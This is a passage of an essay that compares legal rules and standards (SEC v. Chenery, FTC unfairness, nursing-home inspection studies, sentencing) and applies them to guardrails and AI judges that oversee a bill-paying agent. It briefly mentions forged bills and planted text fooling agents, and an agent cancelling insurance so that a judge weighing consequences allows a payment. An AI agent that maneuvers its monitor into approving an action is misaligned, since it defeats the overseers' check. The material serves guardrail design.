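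Suppose there is only one bank and the extra capital is worth 10 to the public. Raising it costs the bank 6 if its costs are low and 14 if they are high, so the regulator wants the capital only if costs are low. Under a rule, the regulator should require the capital if it thinks low costs are more likely than high ones. Under a standard, a low-cost bank could hold little capital and wait. If raising the capital later costs an extra 5, the total is 11, which is more than the public would gain, so the regulator would no longer insist. The bank knows this from the start and never raises the capital, although doing so at the beginning would have produced a net gain of 4.

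These numbers are invented, but the example follows the reasoning of Kotowski and colleagues, who conclude that this tactic doesn't work against rules because they are set before the bank acts. A standard works better when there are many small banks, since no single bank can influence the requirement much and the regulator can still learn from what they do. Even with a large bank, the information may justify tolerating some manipulation.

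An agent can create a similar situation for an AI judge, intentionally or not. Suppose the agent cancels the customer's home insurance and then asks to pay a new insurer she has never used. A judge that considers the consequences may allow the payment, because refusing would leave her uninsured. A rule about payees would still block it. The operator could avoid the dilemma by having the guardrail check the whole plan before the cancellation.

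### Should AI systems follow standards?

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, made an early argument for giving AI agents legal standards. Nobody can list what an agent should do in every situation, and any simpler goal is only a stand-in for what the person wants. Nay imagines an AI financial adviser told to maximize a client's expected wealth at retirement. The adviser takes enormous risks, so its designers tell it instead to maximize the chance of a comfortable amount of wealth. It then buys assets that look valuable on paper but that the client can't sell without destroying their price.

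Human advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. Nay argues that an AI agent told to follow this standard could draw on what courts have said about loyalty and care, and apply the spirit of the instruction in situations its designers never considered. Nay tested language models' understanding of the duty using thousands of labels drawn from US court opinions. A 2020 model scored 27%, which was worse than guessing. OpenAI's latest model at the time scored 78%, and its predecessor scored 73%.

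Those models are now very old, but the later experiments on text and purpose also support the idea that models can apply norms much as people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains that this matters more for standards than for rules, because applying a standard takes a broader capacity for judgment, which usually includes reasoning about purposes. Nay also points out that rules can be less certain than they look, citing an experiment in which 52 programmers separately coded the same speed limits and their programs issued noticeably different tickets.

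The best reply to Nay is that understanding a standard doesn't settle who should have the power to apply it. An agent could understand fiduciary duty perfectly and still be fooled by a forged bill or by text an attacker has planted. Nay's argument is also mainly about how to instruct an agent. A bank could accept all of it, tell the agent to act in the customer's interest, and still require the agent's payments to pass a rule gate. The gate would stop some payments that a loyal adviser would make, and the bank could use Schauer's comparison of errors to judge whether that was worthwhile.

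Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules that governments impose on AI companies, such as bans on certain uses or required test results. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for such rules, and that regulators know less about the technology than its developers do. For example, a ban on using race as a variable may not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race. The ban may even make discrimination worse if it stops developers from checking their models for it.

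Coglianese and Crum would instead require each company to manage its own risks, with continuing human oversight. They compare this to walking a dog on a leash, which lets the dog explore while a person keeps hold.

Their argument is strongest against a single set of rules for all AI. They concede that specific tests still make sense for narrow tools, such as an AI-assisted braking system that has to pass the same test as any other brakes. A guardrail for an agent that only pays bills is similarly narrow, and the company that writes it knows exactly which tools the agent has. The zip code example also counts mainly against rules that ban an input. For a particular hiring tool, a regulator could instead limit how far selection rates may differ between racial groups, whichever variables the model used. That limit would also misfire in some cases, but using zip codes as a proxy for race would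 not get around it.

Flexible oversight also depends on the people who do it. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. A fixed rule to slow down for any object possibly in the car's path might have saved the woman without requiring the software to identify her or the driver to pay attention, but it would also have made the car brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

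## How agencies decide cases that no rule foresaw

Regulatory agencies have long faced the same problem as guardrail operators. Congress gives an agency a broad instruction, such as to keep markets fair, and companies then do things that neither Congress nor the agency foresaw.

A US agency can respond to a case that no rule foresaw in two ways. In rulemaking, it usually publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule that applies to everyone from then on. In adjudication, it decides one party's case, much as a court would, and issues an order that binds that party. The agency's reasons can guide later cases.

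Rulemaking is slow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule in 2019 on what companies must submit to get a new tobacco product approved, and finalized it in October 2021. By then, because of a court deadline, the agency had already begun deciding applications without the rule (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*).

### SEC v. Chenery

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an agency may refuse something that no rule forbids. Under a 1935 law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reviewed plans to reorganise companies that controlled utilities. A plan had to be "fair and equitable" to the people it affected.

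One such company was the Federal Water Service Corporation. While the SEC was considering its reorganisation plans, its managers bought some of its preferred stock on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have converted into more than 10% of a new company's common stock. The managers committed no fraud, concealed nothing, and admitted they wanted to protect their position in the new company. No statute, regulation or court decision prohibited the purchases.

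The SEC would not approve the plan unless the managers gave up these shares for roughly what they had paid. It first claimed that court decisions already barred such trading. In 1943 the Supreme Court set the order aside, because those decisions did not bar it and a court may uphold an agency only on the reasons the agency gave.

The SEC then reached the same result for different reasons. Managers who are reorganising a company control its accounts, its dividends and the plan itself, so they can push down the price of its stock while they are buying. It would be practically impossible to prove afterwards that they hadn't, so the SEC thought even honest managers should not keep the profit.

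This time the Court upheld the order. The managers argued that the SEC could only write a rule for future reorganisations. The Court replied that the SEC had to approve or reject the proposal before it. If the proposal was unfair under the statute, the lack of a rule was no reason to approve it.

A guardrail also has to allow or block every action the agent proposes. If a rule gate allows every action its rules don't mention, its designers have approved in advance all the cases they didn't foresee.

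### Three reasons to decide case by case

The Court said agencies should use rules as much as possible because, unlike courts, they can write them in advance. But it gave three reasons why agencies also need the power to decide case by case, and each corresponds to a way that rule gates fail.

An agency may face a problem that it could not reasonably have foreseen. For the bill-paying agent, this could be emailing the customer's bank statements to a stranger, which a policy about payments doesn't cover.

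An agency may also have too little experience with a problem to adopt a fixed rule. An operator that has seen one forged bill could write a condition based on it, but doesn't yet know what other forgeries look like or how many genuine bills share its features. A condition written too early may mostly block legitimate payments.

Finally, a problem may vary too much for any general rule. In the Slack tests by Yu and colleagues, for example, a rule based on what the user had named couldn't separate useful links from planted ones.

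These reasons don't excuse a gap the bank had already foreseen, such as the missing approval check for payments above $1,000. By the Court's reasoning, the bank should write a rule requiring that check instead of leaving the decision to an AI judge.

American courts also let agencies decide case by case outside these three situations. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, asked the SEC in 2022 for rules on when digital assets count as securities. The SEC refused, and Coinbase argued in court that none of the three situations applied. In *Coinbase Inc v. SEC* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that *Chenery* does not limit case-by-case decisions to those situations. But it ordered the SEC to explain its refusal properly, because the agency had given its reasons in a single paragraph.

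### Laws written because lists run out

Congress sometimes gives an agency a catch-all power because it expects any list of prohibited conduct to be incomplete. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 banned "unfair methods of competition" without listing them. The congressional committee that settled the final text explained that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", and that if Congress banned every unfair practice it knew of, it would immediately have to start again. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers directly.

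To prove that a practice is unfair to consumers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Suppose a company's software emails customers' bank statements to strangers. The practice would probably be unfair under this test, even though the test mentions neither email nor bank statements, because customers could suffer fraud, couldn't prevent the emails and would gain nothing from them. The test gives a decision-maker much more guidance than the word "unfair" does because it specifies the kind of harm, though not the conduct that causes it.

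According to Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, the FTC enforces the ban by filing a complaint and holding a hearing before an administrative law judge, after which it can order the company to stop. They say the FTC had no other enforcement power for its first half-century, and they think this best explains why Congress defined the offence so broadly. Congress gave the FTC more ways to seek money in court in the 1970s. But to win compensation for consumers after an order to stop, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can therefore stop a new practice more easily than it can make a company pay for it.

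Workplace safety law has a similar catch-all. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has detailed standards for scaffolding, machinery and other sources of danger. Where no standard applies, it can rely on the general duty clause of a 1970 statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The government must prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it.

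In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed a trainer. No safety standard covered performing with killer whales, so the government cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, partly because SeaWorld's precautions and incident reports showed that it knew of the danger.

The clause covers dangers missing from the rules only if they are "recognized", meaning known to the employer or its industry, so it wouldn't cover one that nobody had noticed. Most of the attacks in Yang's set of new actions were probably also missing from the rules but known to the industry. The FTC's test doesn't require anyone to have recognized the danger beforehand, so it is a better model for a policy meant to cover novel harms. But the FTC can often wait until consumers have been hurt, whereas a guardrail has to predict the injury from a proposed action.

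### Fair notice

Deciding case by case can be unfair to people who had no way to know what the agency would decide. Justice Robert Jackson made this objection in his dissent in *Chenery*. The managers had broken no law, and anyone else who bought the same stock at the same time and price could keep it. The Court had deferred to the SEC's experience while admitting that the SEC had never faced this problem. Jackson also doubted that the SEC's verdict was repeatable. In a letter to another justice, which Lawson and Postell quote, he wrote that the SEC had decided "without any reference to considerations that would govern it in the same case tomorrow".

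The Court answered that the first decision on any new question is retroactive, whether a court or an agency makes it. The test is whether the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct outweighs the harm of allowing a result that defeats the statute's purpose. In *Chenery*, the managers lost a profit they had expected but got back what they had paid, with interest. The Court weighed that loss against the danger of letting managers trade in their company's stock while they controlled its reorganisation.

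That balance would probably look different if the SEC had fined the managers. Judge Bibas, in a separate opinion in the Coinbase case, argues that people need clearer notice of laws that punish than of laws that only compensate victims. Punishment is meant to deter and to blame, and it can't fairly do either to someone who couldn't have known the conduct was forbidden.

Bibas also gives an example of how inconsistent case-by-case enforcement can be. The SEC sued the exchanges Coinbase and Binance one day apart in June 2023. It named six digital assets as securities in the Coinbase suit but left them out of the Binance suit, although Binance offered them too. It did the reverse with three others. The SEC described both lists as incomplete, so the suits don't strictly contradict each other, but a company trying to work out which assets were securities could have drawn different conclusions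 from each.

Under the court's main opinion, a lack of fair notice can be a defence when an agency brings an enforcement case, but this doesn't oblige the agency to write rules first, since an agency doesn't have to list every way a law might apply.

The Supreme Court has since made it easier for the SEC to recover illegal profits. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that in *Sripetch v. SEC* the Court measured the amount by what the wrongdoer gained, so the SEC doesn't have to show that victims lost money. The order in *Chenery* also focused on the managers' gain rather than any proven loss to investors. But the objection about notice is much stronger in *Chenery*, because the managers' purchases were legal when they made them.

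### Explaining a change of position

An agency that decides case by case may also treat similar cases differently over time. American law allows this if the agency explains itself. If a court finds that the agency has changed an existing policy, the agency must show that it knows it is changing course, give good reasons for the new policy, and consider people who relied heavily on the old one. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better.

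In *Wages and White Lion*, two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids accused the FDA of changing its position without explanation. The FDA had refused to approve their products, partly because the companies hadn't shown that their dessert, candy and fruit flavours had benefits over tobacco flavour. The FDA's earlier guidance had never asked for precisely that comparison, but it had told companies to compare their products with others and had warned that sweet flavours attract young people. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the requirement was a predictable extension of the guidance, so the FDA had not changed its position.

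The FDA had called the marketing plans critical to its review, then didn't evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency". A lower court found this was an error, and the FDA didn't contest that finding. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether the error was harmless.

The FDA mostly won because it had promised so little in its guidance. Agencies therefore have a reason to keep their guidance vague, since nobody can show that an agency has departed from a position it never took. In The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), the law professor Erika Lietzan finds the decision unsurprising because the FDA has worked out its standards this way for decades. But she objects that companies have to piece the rules together from whatever they can learn about individual decisions.

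An AI judge's policy can have the same weakness. If the whole policy is "block harmful actions", almost any verdict is consistent with it, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether the judge's standards have changed. The auditor would have to compare the judge's verdicts on similar cases.

### The case against Chenery

Lawson and Postell argue, mainly on constitutional grounds, that courts should abandon the *Chenery* doctrine or limit it strictly. In their view, Congress can make general laws but, with narrow exceptions, can't decide individual cases. It therefore has no power to create new law by deciding a case, so it can't give that power to an agency. They argue that the agency's own executive power only allows it to carry out existing law.

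They limit this argument to decisions that take away someone's life, liberty or property, and accept that most agency adjudication is constitutional because it concerns government benefits. They also concede that a direct constitutional challenge would almost certainly fail under current law, and propose instead that courts presume an agency can't make law through adjudication.

They also argue that lawyers have read too much into the 1947 decision. Only four justices signed the opinion, which left the choice between rules and individual decisions "primarily" to the agency. In 1974 the Court added that relying on individual decisions could sometimes be an abuse of discretion.

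A 1969 case shows how hard it is to solve the notice problem within adjudication. The National Labor Relations Board had announced in an earlier case that employers would have to give unions a list of eligible voters before a workplace election. Out of fairness, it applied the requirement only to later elections. Four justices said that the Board had in effect made a rule without following rulemaking procedure. They still ordered a later employer to hand over its list, because the Board had directed that employer individually to do so.

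Lawson and Postell report that the SEC never applied its *Chenery* principle in another reorganisation, so Jackson's doubt about "the same case tomorrow" seems to have been justified. They also describe the Drug Enforcement Administration, which can revoke a pharmacy's registration for filling prescriptions despite "red flags" of drug abuse but has never published a list of these red flags. They cite a research centre's finding that this makes pharmacies reluctant to fill prescriptions for drugs that treat opioid addiction. An unpredictable standard can therefore prevent useful conduct that the agency never meant to stop.

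### What recent decisions changed

The Supreme Court has cut back agencies' powers in several ways since 2024, but it has kept the *Chenery* doctrine, under which agencies are generally free to develop standards through rules or individual orders unless Congress says otherwise. All nine justices accepted the doctrine in *Wages and White Lion*, so it matters much less now that few justices signed the 1947 opinion. The Court left open whether the tobacco statute itself required rulemaking and whether the companies had a separate constitutional right to clearer notice.

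Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026), a supplement to their legal textbook, covers the end of *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, so an agency that reads a broad phrase in a new way is more likely to lose in court.

Penalties now require more procedure too. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that in 2024 the Supreme Court barred the SEC from imposing civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, because defendants had a right to a jury. In June 2026 the Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to keep issuing penalty orders, including one for about $57 million against AT&T, because nobody has to pay unless the government first proves its case in a new trial, with a jury available.

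Later that month, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), presidents may now fire most of these officials at will, with a narrow exception for the Federal Reserve. Standards that agencies develop case by case will probably change more often when a new president takes office, which makes the duty to explain changes more important.

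### What carries over to guardrails

When a guardrail blocks a payment, the agent receives an error and can try something else or ask the customer. This doesn't punish the agent, so the objection that the agent lacked fair notice is weak. The block is more like the SEC refusing to approve a plan than like a fine. An operator can therefore reasonably let an AI judge block an action for a reason that no rule covers.

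But the people who rely on the agent may still suffer. If a judge blocks a legitimate rent payment, the customer may owe a late fee. A developer may build a product around actions that the guardrail has always allowed, only for the guardrail to block them after an update. Developers who can't predict the verdicts may also remove useful features, much as pharmacies avoid filling legitimate prescriptions.

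The operator can reduce this unfairness by treating penalties differently from blocks. Suppose a judge decides for the first time that an agent may not email bank statements to an outside address. It can block the email immediately. But if the operator also suspends the developer's account, it punishes the developer for breaking a standard that nobody had announced. As with the FTC's orders to stop, the operator could tell the developer about the new restriction and penalize only later violations. A developer who deliberately built an agent to steal data would have a much weaker complaint, because anyone would know that was wrong.

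People also need to know what the guardrail decided and why, even when they couldn't have known the standard in advance. According to Earthjustice, a federal appeals court found in November 2026 that some of Florida's notices ending Medicaid benefits were unconstitutional because they didn't adequately communicate the decision or the reasons for it. Most guardrail operators are private companies with no such constitutional duty, but their customers have a similar practical need. A customer who sees only "payment failed" can't tell whether to correct the account number or find another way to pay the rent.

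Updates to an AI judge are harder to fit into the legal model. An agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is doing so, but an operator can install a new version of a model without realising it applies the policy differently. To meet the same requirement, the operator would have to run the new version on past cases before it takes effect and check which verdicts change.

AI judges differ most from agencies in how their decisions are reviewed. The SEC had to defend its decision in *Chenery* before the Supreme Court twice, and it lost the first time because its reasons were wrong. An AI judge may decide thousands of cases a day without anyone checking its reasons. An operator that cites *Chenery* to justify giving an AI judge this much discretion also needs to give people some way to challenge the judge's verdicts.

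## Whether precise rules make human officials consistent

A long book of precise rules may produce less agreement among officials than a short list of vague standards. Two people usually agree more often when they apply a single precise instruction, such as a speed limit of 60, than when they apply a vague one, but officials usually have to apply a whole rulebook. An operator who can't check thousands of verdicts a day therefore might not make them more consistent by writing a more precise policy.

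### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

The main evidence on this question comes from *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), which compared how Australian and American officials inspect nursing homes. After a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including staff respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". Inspectors had some guidance on what to look for but no fixed procedure for rating each standard. Braithwaite and Braithwaite were embarrassed by the standards at first and expected inspectors to disagree about them.

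They tested this in a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and did not discuss the standards until both had finished. They gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes. Their total scores across all 31 standards had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency.

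American inspectors had far more to check. By 1986 they had over 500 federal standards, and with state rules added, most inspectors were responsible for more than a thousand. In Tennessee, two teams inspected the same 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only 25% of the regulations that the first had cited. In Wisconsin, federal inspectors visited 20 homes about a month after state inspectors. Together they cited 437 deficiencies and agreed on 8% of them.

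In both states the second team found more deficiencies than the first, and in Tennessee it found twice as many. Fixes that homes made between visits don't explain the increase, because they should have left fewer deficiencies to find. An internal government memorandum on the Wisconsin visits concluded that most of the problems the federal team found had already existed and that the state team should have caught them.

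### How a long rulebook leads to disagreement

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also drew on observations of 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. They concluded that no American team could keep all its rules in mind, and inspectors forgot some completely. One inspector in the Midwest said they repeatedly cited about 10% of the state rules and never used most of the others. What a team noticed also depended on who was in it, since nurses tended to find nursing problems and pharmacists found pharmacy problems.

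Inspectors often decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite, and several might fit. If staff tied a resident to a chair without good reason, they could be breaking rules on restraints, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. One team might cite all four and another only one. Inspectors could also choose strategically. Citing a rule that the home had broken the year before gave it a repeat violation, while citing a different rule for the same problem might have no real consequences. The team leader then marked every remaining rule as met, usually without reading it.

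A precise rule leaves an inspector little discretion in applying it, but an inspector who has a thousand such rules can choose which ones to enforce. Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a reliability paradox, because trying to make each part of the law consistent makes the whole less consistent.

Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They listed the good and bad evidence for each, went back for more if they didn't have enough, and explained every rating to the home's managers.

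American rules also caused inconsistency when they didn't fit their purpose. An inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either one would have been upsetting, so he ignored the violation but warned the managers that another inspector might cite them. Australian inspectors only had to ask whether the arrangement was bad for the residents.

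Some of the Australian standards were less vague in practice than they looked, because they became questions of fact once inspectors knew whose opinion counted. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, for example, but they can agree on whether the residents like it.

Precise procedures were also easier to game. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in residents who were asleep. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) call this ritualism, which means following the approved procedure while losing sight of its goal.

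### Doubts about the comparison

The Australian and American percentages measure different things. Suppose two teams check a home against 500 rules. Each cites ten violations, and four are the same. The second team has confirmed 40% of the first team's citations, which is how the Tennessee study measured agreement. The teams agree on four of the 16 rules that either cited, or 25%, which is closer to the Wisconsin measure. But they also agree that the home complied with the other 484 rules, so they gave the same rating on 488 of 500, or 98%. The Australian figure of 88% is this last kind of percentage, because it includes homes that both sides passed.

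Such high agreement would mean little if almost every home passed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite found that fewer than half of the ratings were "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, and that the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. The Australian agreement therefore seems real, but the gap between the countries is smaller than the figures of 88% and 8% suggest.

The figure of 0.93 is for total scores, and two inspectors can give a home the same total while failing it on different standards. A fair comparison would use American totals. *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process* (Lee, Gajewski and Thompson, 2006) reported these for Kansas, where two teams inspected homes together and so saw the same evidence. The teams' total numbers of deficiencies had a reliability of 0.87, which isn't far below the Australian result. But the teams often disagreed about how serious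 a deficiency was or which regulation the home had broken.

Much of the paradox may therefore come from how inspectors classify problems rather than whether they notice them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite anticipated the objection that an inspector with 500 rules has 499 wrong ones to choose from, while an inspector with 31 has only 30. They reply that this explanation doesn't help a home that inspectors have treated inconsistently. They are right when the choice of rule affects the penalty, as it does with repeat violations. The inconsistency matters less if both teams would have ordered the home to fix the same problem.

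The delays between the American visits probably mattered too. In another study, two teams visited 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time, and 58% of the deficiencies were cited by both teams. That is much higher than the 8% in Wisconsin, even though the inspectors again used American rules.

On the Australian side, a single nurse took the place of a second team. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected this to reduce agreement, since one person would miss things that a team noticed. When the nurse and the team discussed their findings, the nurse admitted to missing evidence more often than the team did, and the reliability of the total scores rose to 0.96 after these discussions. A more serious limit is that each comparison was within one state. From their own fieldwork, Braithwaite and Braithwaite were inclined to think that inspectors in different Australian states applied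 the standards quite differently.

The two systems also differed in more than the number of rules. Australian homes were smaller, and 93% of their directors had taken a course on the standards. Some evidence from within the United States avoids these differences. In a Wisconsin pilot study, pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on 11 criteria, with an average reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this short list had almost no relationship to the number of citations from government inspectors (a correlation of 0.12). American professionals could evidently agree about a home's quality when they used a short list, and the official citations measured something else.

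Finally, inspectors can agree because they all miss the same things. Australian teams checked whether residents controlled their own money by asking staff and residents. Two teams would usually give the same rating this way, but a full audit of the accounts might find that the home was cheating residents. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases. Australian visits consistently missed such errors.

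Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", because all the samples were small and all the studies had flaws. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that more precise rules always produce more agreement, but not to establish that broad standards generally do better.

### Later studies of inspectors

Later evidence supports the claim that American inspectors had too much to do. For *Nursing Homes* (2009), 2,340 nursing-home inspectors answered questions from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Of these, 46% said that weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks, contributed to serious problems being missed or understated. But nearly three-quarters of the directors of state inspection agencies reported frequent staff shortages, and many blamed inexperience, so the rulebook was only part of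 the problem.

Inspectors also varied widely between states. In 2005, GAO reported that one state had found serious deficiencies in about 6% of its nursing homes and another in about 54%, under the same federal standards. Real differences in care could explain some of that gap, but they don't explain why inspectors disagree about the same home. GAO's *Nursing Home Understatement Update* found that about 70% of federal re-inspections turned up at least one lesser deficiency that the state team had missed.

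Other evaluators drew the opposite lesson from similar results. In *The Broken Promise of OBRA ’87*, Harkins describes a 1996 government-commissioned evaluation which found that inspectors missed 64% of the problems with preventing and treating pressure sores, and that 28% of their citations on the subject were unjustified. The evaluators thought inspectors struggled to be consistent because they had too few instructions on which residents to examine and what counted as a deficiency. Harkins, a lawyer who once represented a nursing-home company in a suit over the inspection system, also recalls that people had blamed inconsistency on vague criteria before the 1987 reforms. American inspectors thus had more rules than they could check, without enough guidance on how to apply some of them.

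Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that the American ratings still predict which homes are better than others, even though homes improve their care for the inspection and mostly revert as soon as it ends.

Research on other kinds of inspection suggests that neither precise rules nor a short list of them is enough to make inspectors consistent. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* reports that experienced pharmacy inspectors in Uganda had a median agreement of only 71%, even though they had trained on a thoroughly piloted tool with 67 specific measures. District inspectors reached the same certification decision as an expert in only three of eight pharmacies. Failing one critical measure was enough to deny certification, and the district inspectors wrongly certified four pharmacies because, in each, they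 answered one critical measure differently from the expert.

English hospital inspectors had only five broad categories, including safety, caring and leadership, and still had trouble telling them apart. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, asked 286 inspectors to read ten short descriptions of hospital services, choose a category for each and rate the service from inadequate to outstanding. They used the answers to simulate teams of five. On Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, the teams scored 0.85 for the rating but only 0.55 for the category. A lack of interpreters, for example, could be a failure of safety or of responsiveness. The Kansas inspectors had the same difficulty with hundreds of regulations. Officials seem to disagree about categories whenever the categories overlap, and a long rulebook creates more overlaps.

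### When discretion produces large disparities

Broad standards can also lead to extreme inconsistency. To get asylum in the United States, a person generally has to show a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Since the applicants came from the same country and clerks generally assigned cases at random, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

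The asylum standard is no vaguer than "homelike environment", but it is harder to apply. An Australian inspector could ask residents whether they felt at home. An immigration judge often has to decide alone whether to believe a story that no document can confirm, and then predict what would happen to the asylum seeker in another country.

Criminal sentencing is a better test of precise rules, because American law moved toward them and then partly back. According to *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (Covey, 2016), federal judges could once choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. In 1972 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, complained that judges had no guidance on whether a guilty plea or regular churchgoing should affect a sentence, and that they weighed such facts in conflicting ways. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines.

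The federal sentencing guidelines made judges' sentences more consistent. A 1999 study by Anderson and colleagues, cited by Covey, found that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% before the guidelines to 11% in their early years. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014) examined more than 600,000 defendants and found that the differences between judges had doubled since the ruling. Together, these findings are strong evidence that binding rules can make officials more consistent.

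But equality in sentencing takes more than agreement between judges. Covey reports that racial disparities grew under the guidelines, which some researchers attribute to mandatory minimum sentences. A minimum that every judge applies in the same way can still fall more heavily on one group. Rules can also shift discretion from judges to prosecutors. If the charge largely determines the sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge has much of the power the judge used to have, like an inspector choosing which rule to cite.

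Covey concludes that firm rules cannot make criminal sentences both uniform and proportionate, because more of one always means less of the other. That seems too strong, because if two judges give different sentences for the same crime only because one judge is harsher, a rule that brings their sentences closer need not make either less proportionate. His argument works better for cases that differ in ways the rule ignores.

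Disability benefits show how a rule can settle one part of a decision and leave the rest open. Officials decide whether an applicant could do some job that exists in the national economy. They used to rely on experts who testified about available jobs, and similar applicants sometimes got different answers. In 1978 the government adopted a table, known as the grid. Officials look up an applicant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, and in many cases the table gives the result. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the grid, holding that the government could settle the general question of what jobs exist by rule as long as it assessed each applicant's abilities individually.

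Two judges who enter the same four facts into the grid will get the same answer, but they may disagree about the facts, because a judge still has to decide how much an applicant can lift or whether to believe her about her pain. In 2017, when the grid had been in use for almost 40 years, GAO estimated that the approval rate for a typical appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it.

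### Predictable to whom?

The people officials govern care more about whether they can predict the verdict than about whether officials agree with each other. In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, Raban (2010) argues that vague standards often make verdicts easier for them to predict than clear rules do. Legal theorists usually assume the reverse, but Raban thinks they confuse what a lawyer can predict, given the facts and the rule, with what ordinary people can predict when they act.

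One of his examples is a Michigan law on insurance claims that barred customers from recovering any loss that occurred more than a year before they sued. A customer corresponded with his insurer for two years before it rejected his claim. He sued, and the court applied the text as written and refused to compensate him for losses more than a year old. A lawyer could easily have predicted this, but a customer would hardly expect to have to sue an insurer that hadn't yet rejected his claim. A vaguer standard that allowed for the insurer's delay would have been closer to what he expected.

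Raban argues that people mostly plan by ordinary ideas of fairness and good faith and rarely look up the law, so a legal standard that copies those ideas will usually match their expectations. He concedes that insurers and other experienced parties study the rules in advance. He offers cases and reasoning rather than measurements, which show that standards can be more predictable than rules but not how often they are.

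In the Australian study, 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes on the 31 standards after an inspection. They agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings on average, and the two sets of total scores had a correlation of 0.88. The directors may already have known what the inspectors thought, so this isn't a clean test of whether they could predict the ratings. It does suggest that people subject to a vague standard can come to understand it much as its enforcers do. The directors had help, since the industry had negotiated the standards and nearly all the directors had taken the course.

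The bill-paying agent's customer is in a similar position to Raban's policyholder when the rule gate blocks payment of her genuine bill. The developer who wrote the rule could have predicted this, but the customer probably couldn't. An AI judge that interpreted her request as she meant it would surprise her less often, provided it could recognise a forged bill.

### Long policies for guardrails

The overload that Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe doesn't affect a rule gate, because the software can check every action against all of its rules, even if there are 500. When rules overlap, it can record every rule that an action breaks instead of only one.

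The people who build the gate can still be overloaded by a long policy. They have to decide which parts to turn into code, and two teams may choose differently. The automatic translation that Yu and colleagues tested skipped two sections of an airline's policy, and a second team might have covered those and missed something else. Each gate's verdicts would be repeatable, but the two gates would give different verdicts on some actions. An operator could check for this by having two teams encode the policy separately and running both gates on the same actions.

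The disability grid points to another weakness, which is that a precise rule can depend on inconsistent human judgments. Suppose a gate blocks emails that send confidential documents outside the company, and it relies on managers to label those documents. If one manager marks every draft as confidential and another marks almost nothing, the gate will treat similar emails differently depending on whose documents they contain. An auditor who reruns the gate will get the same verdicts and won't notice the problem without examining the labels.

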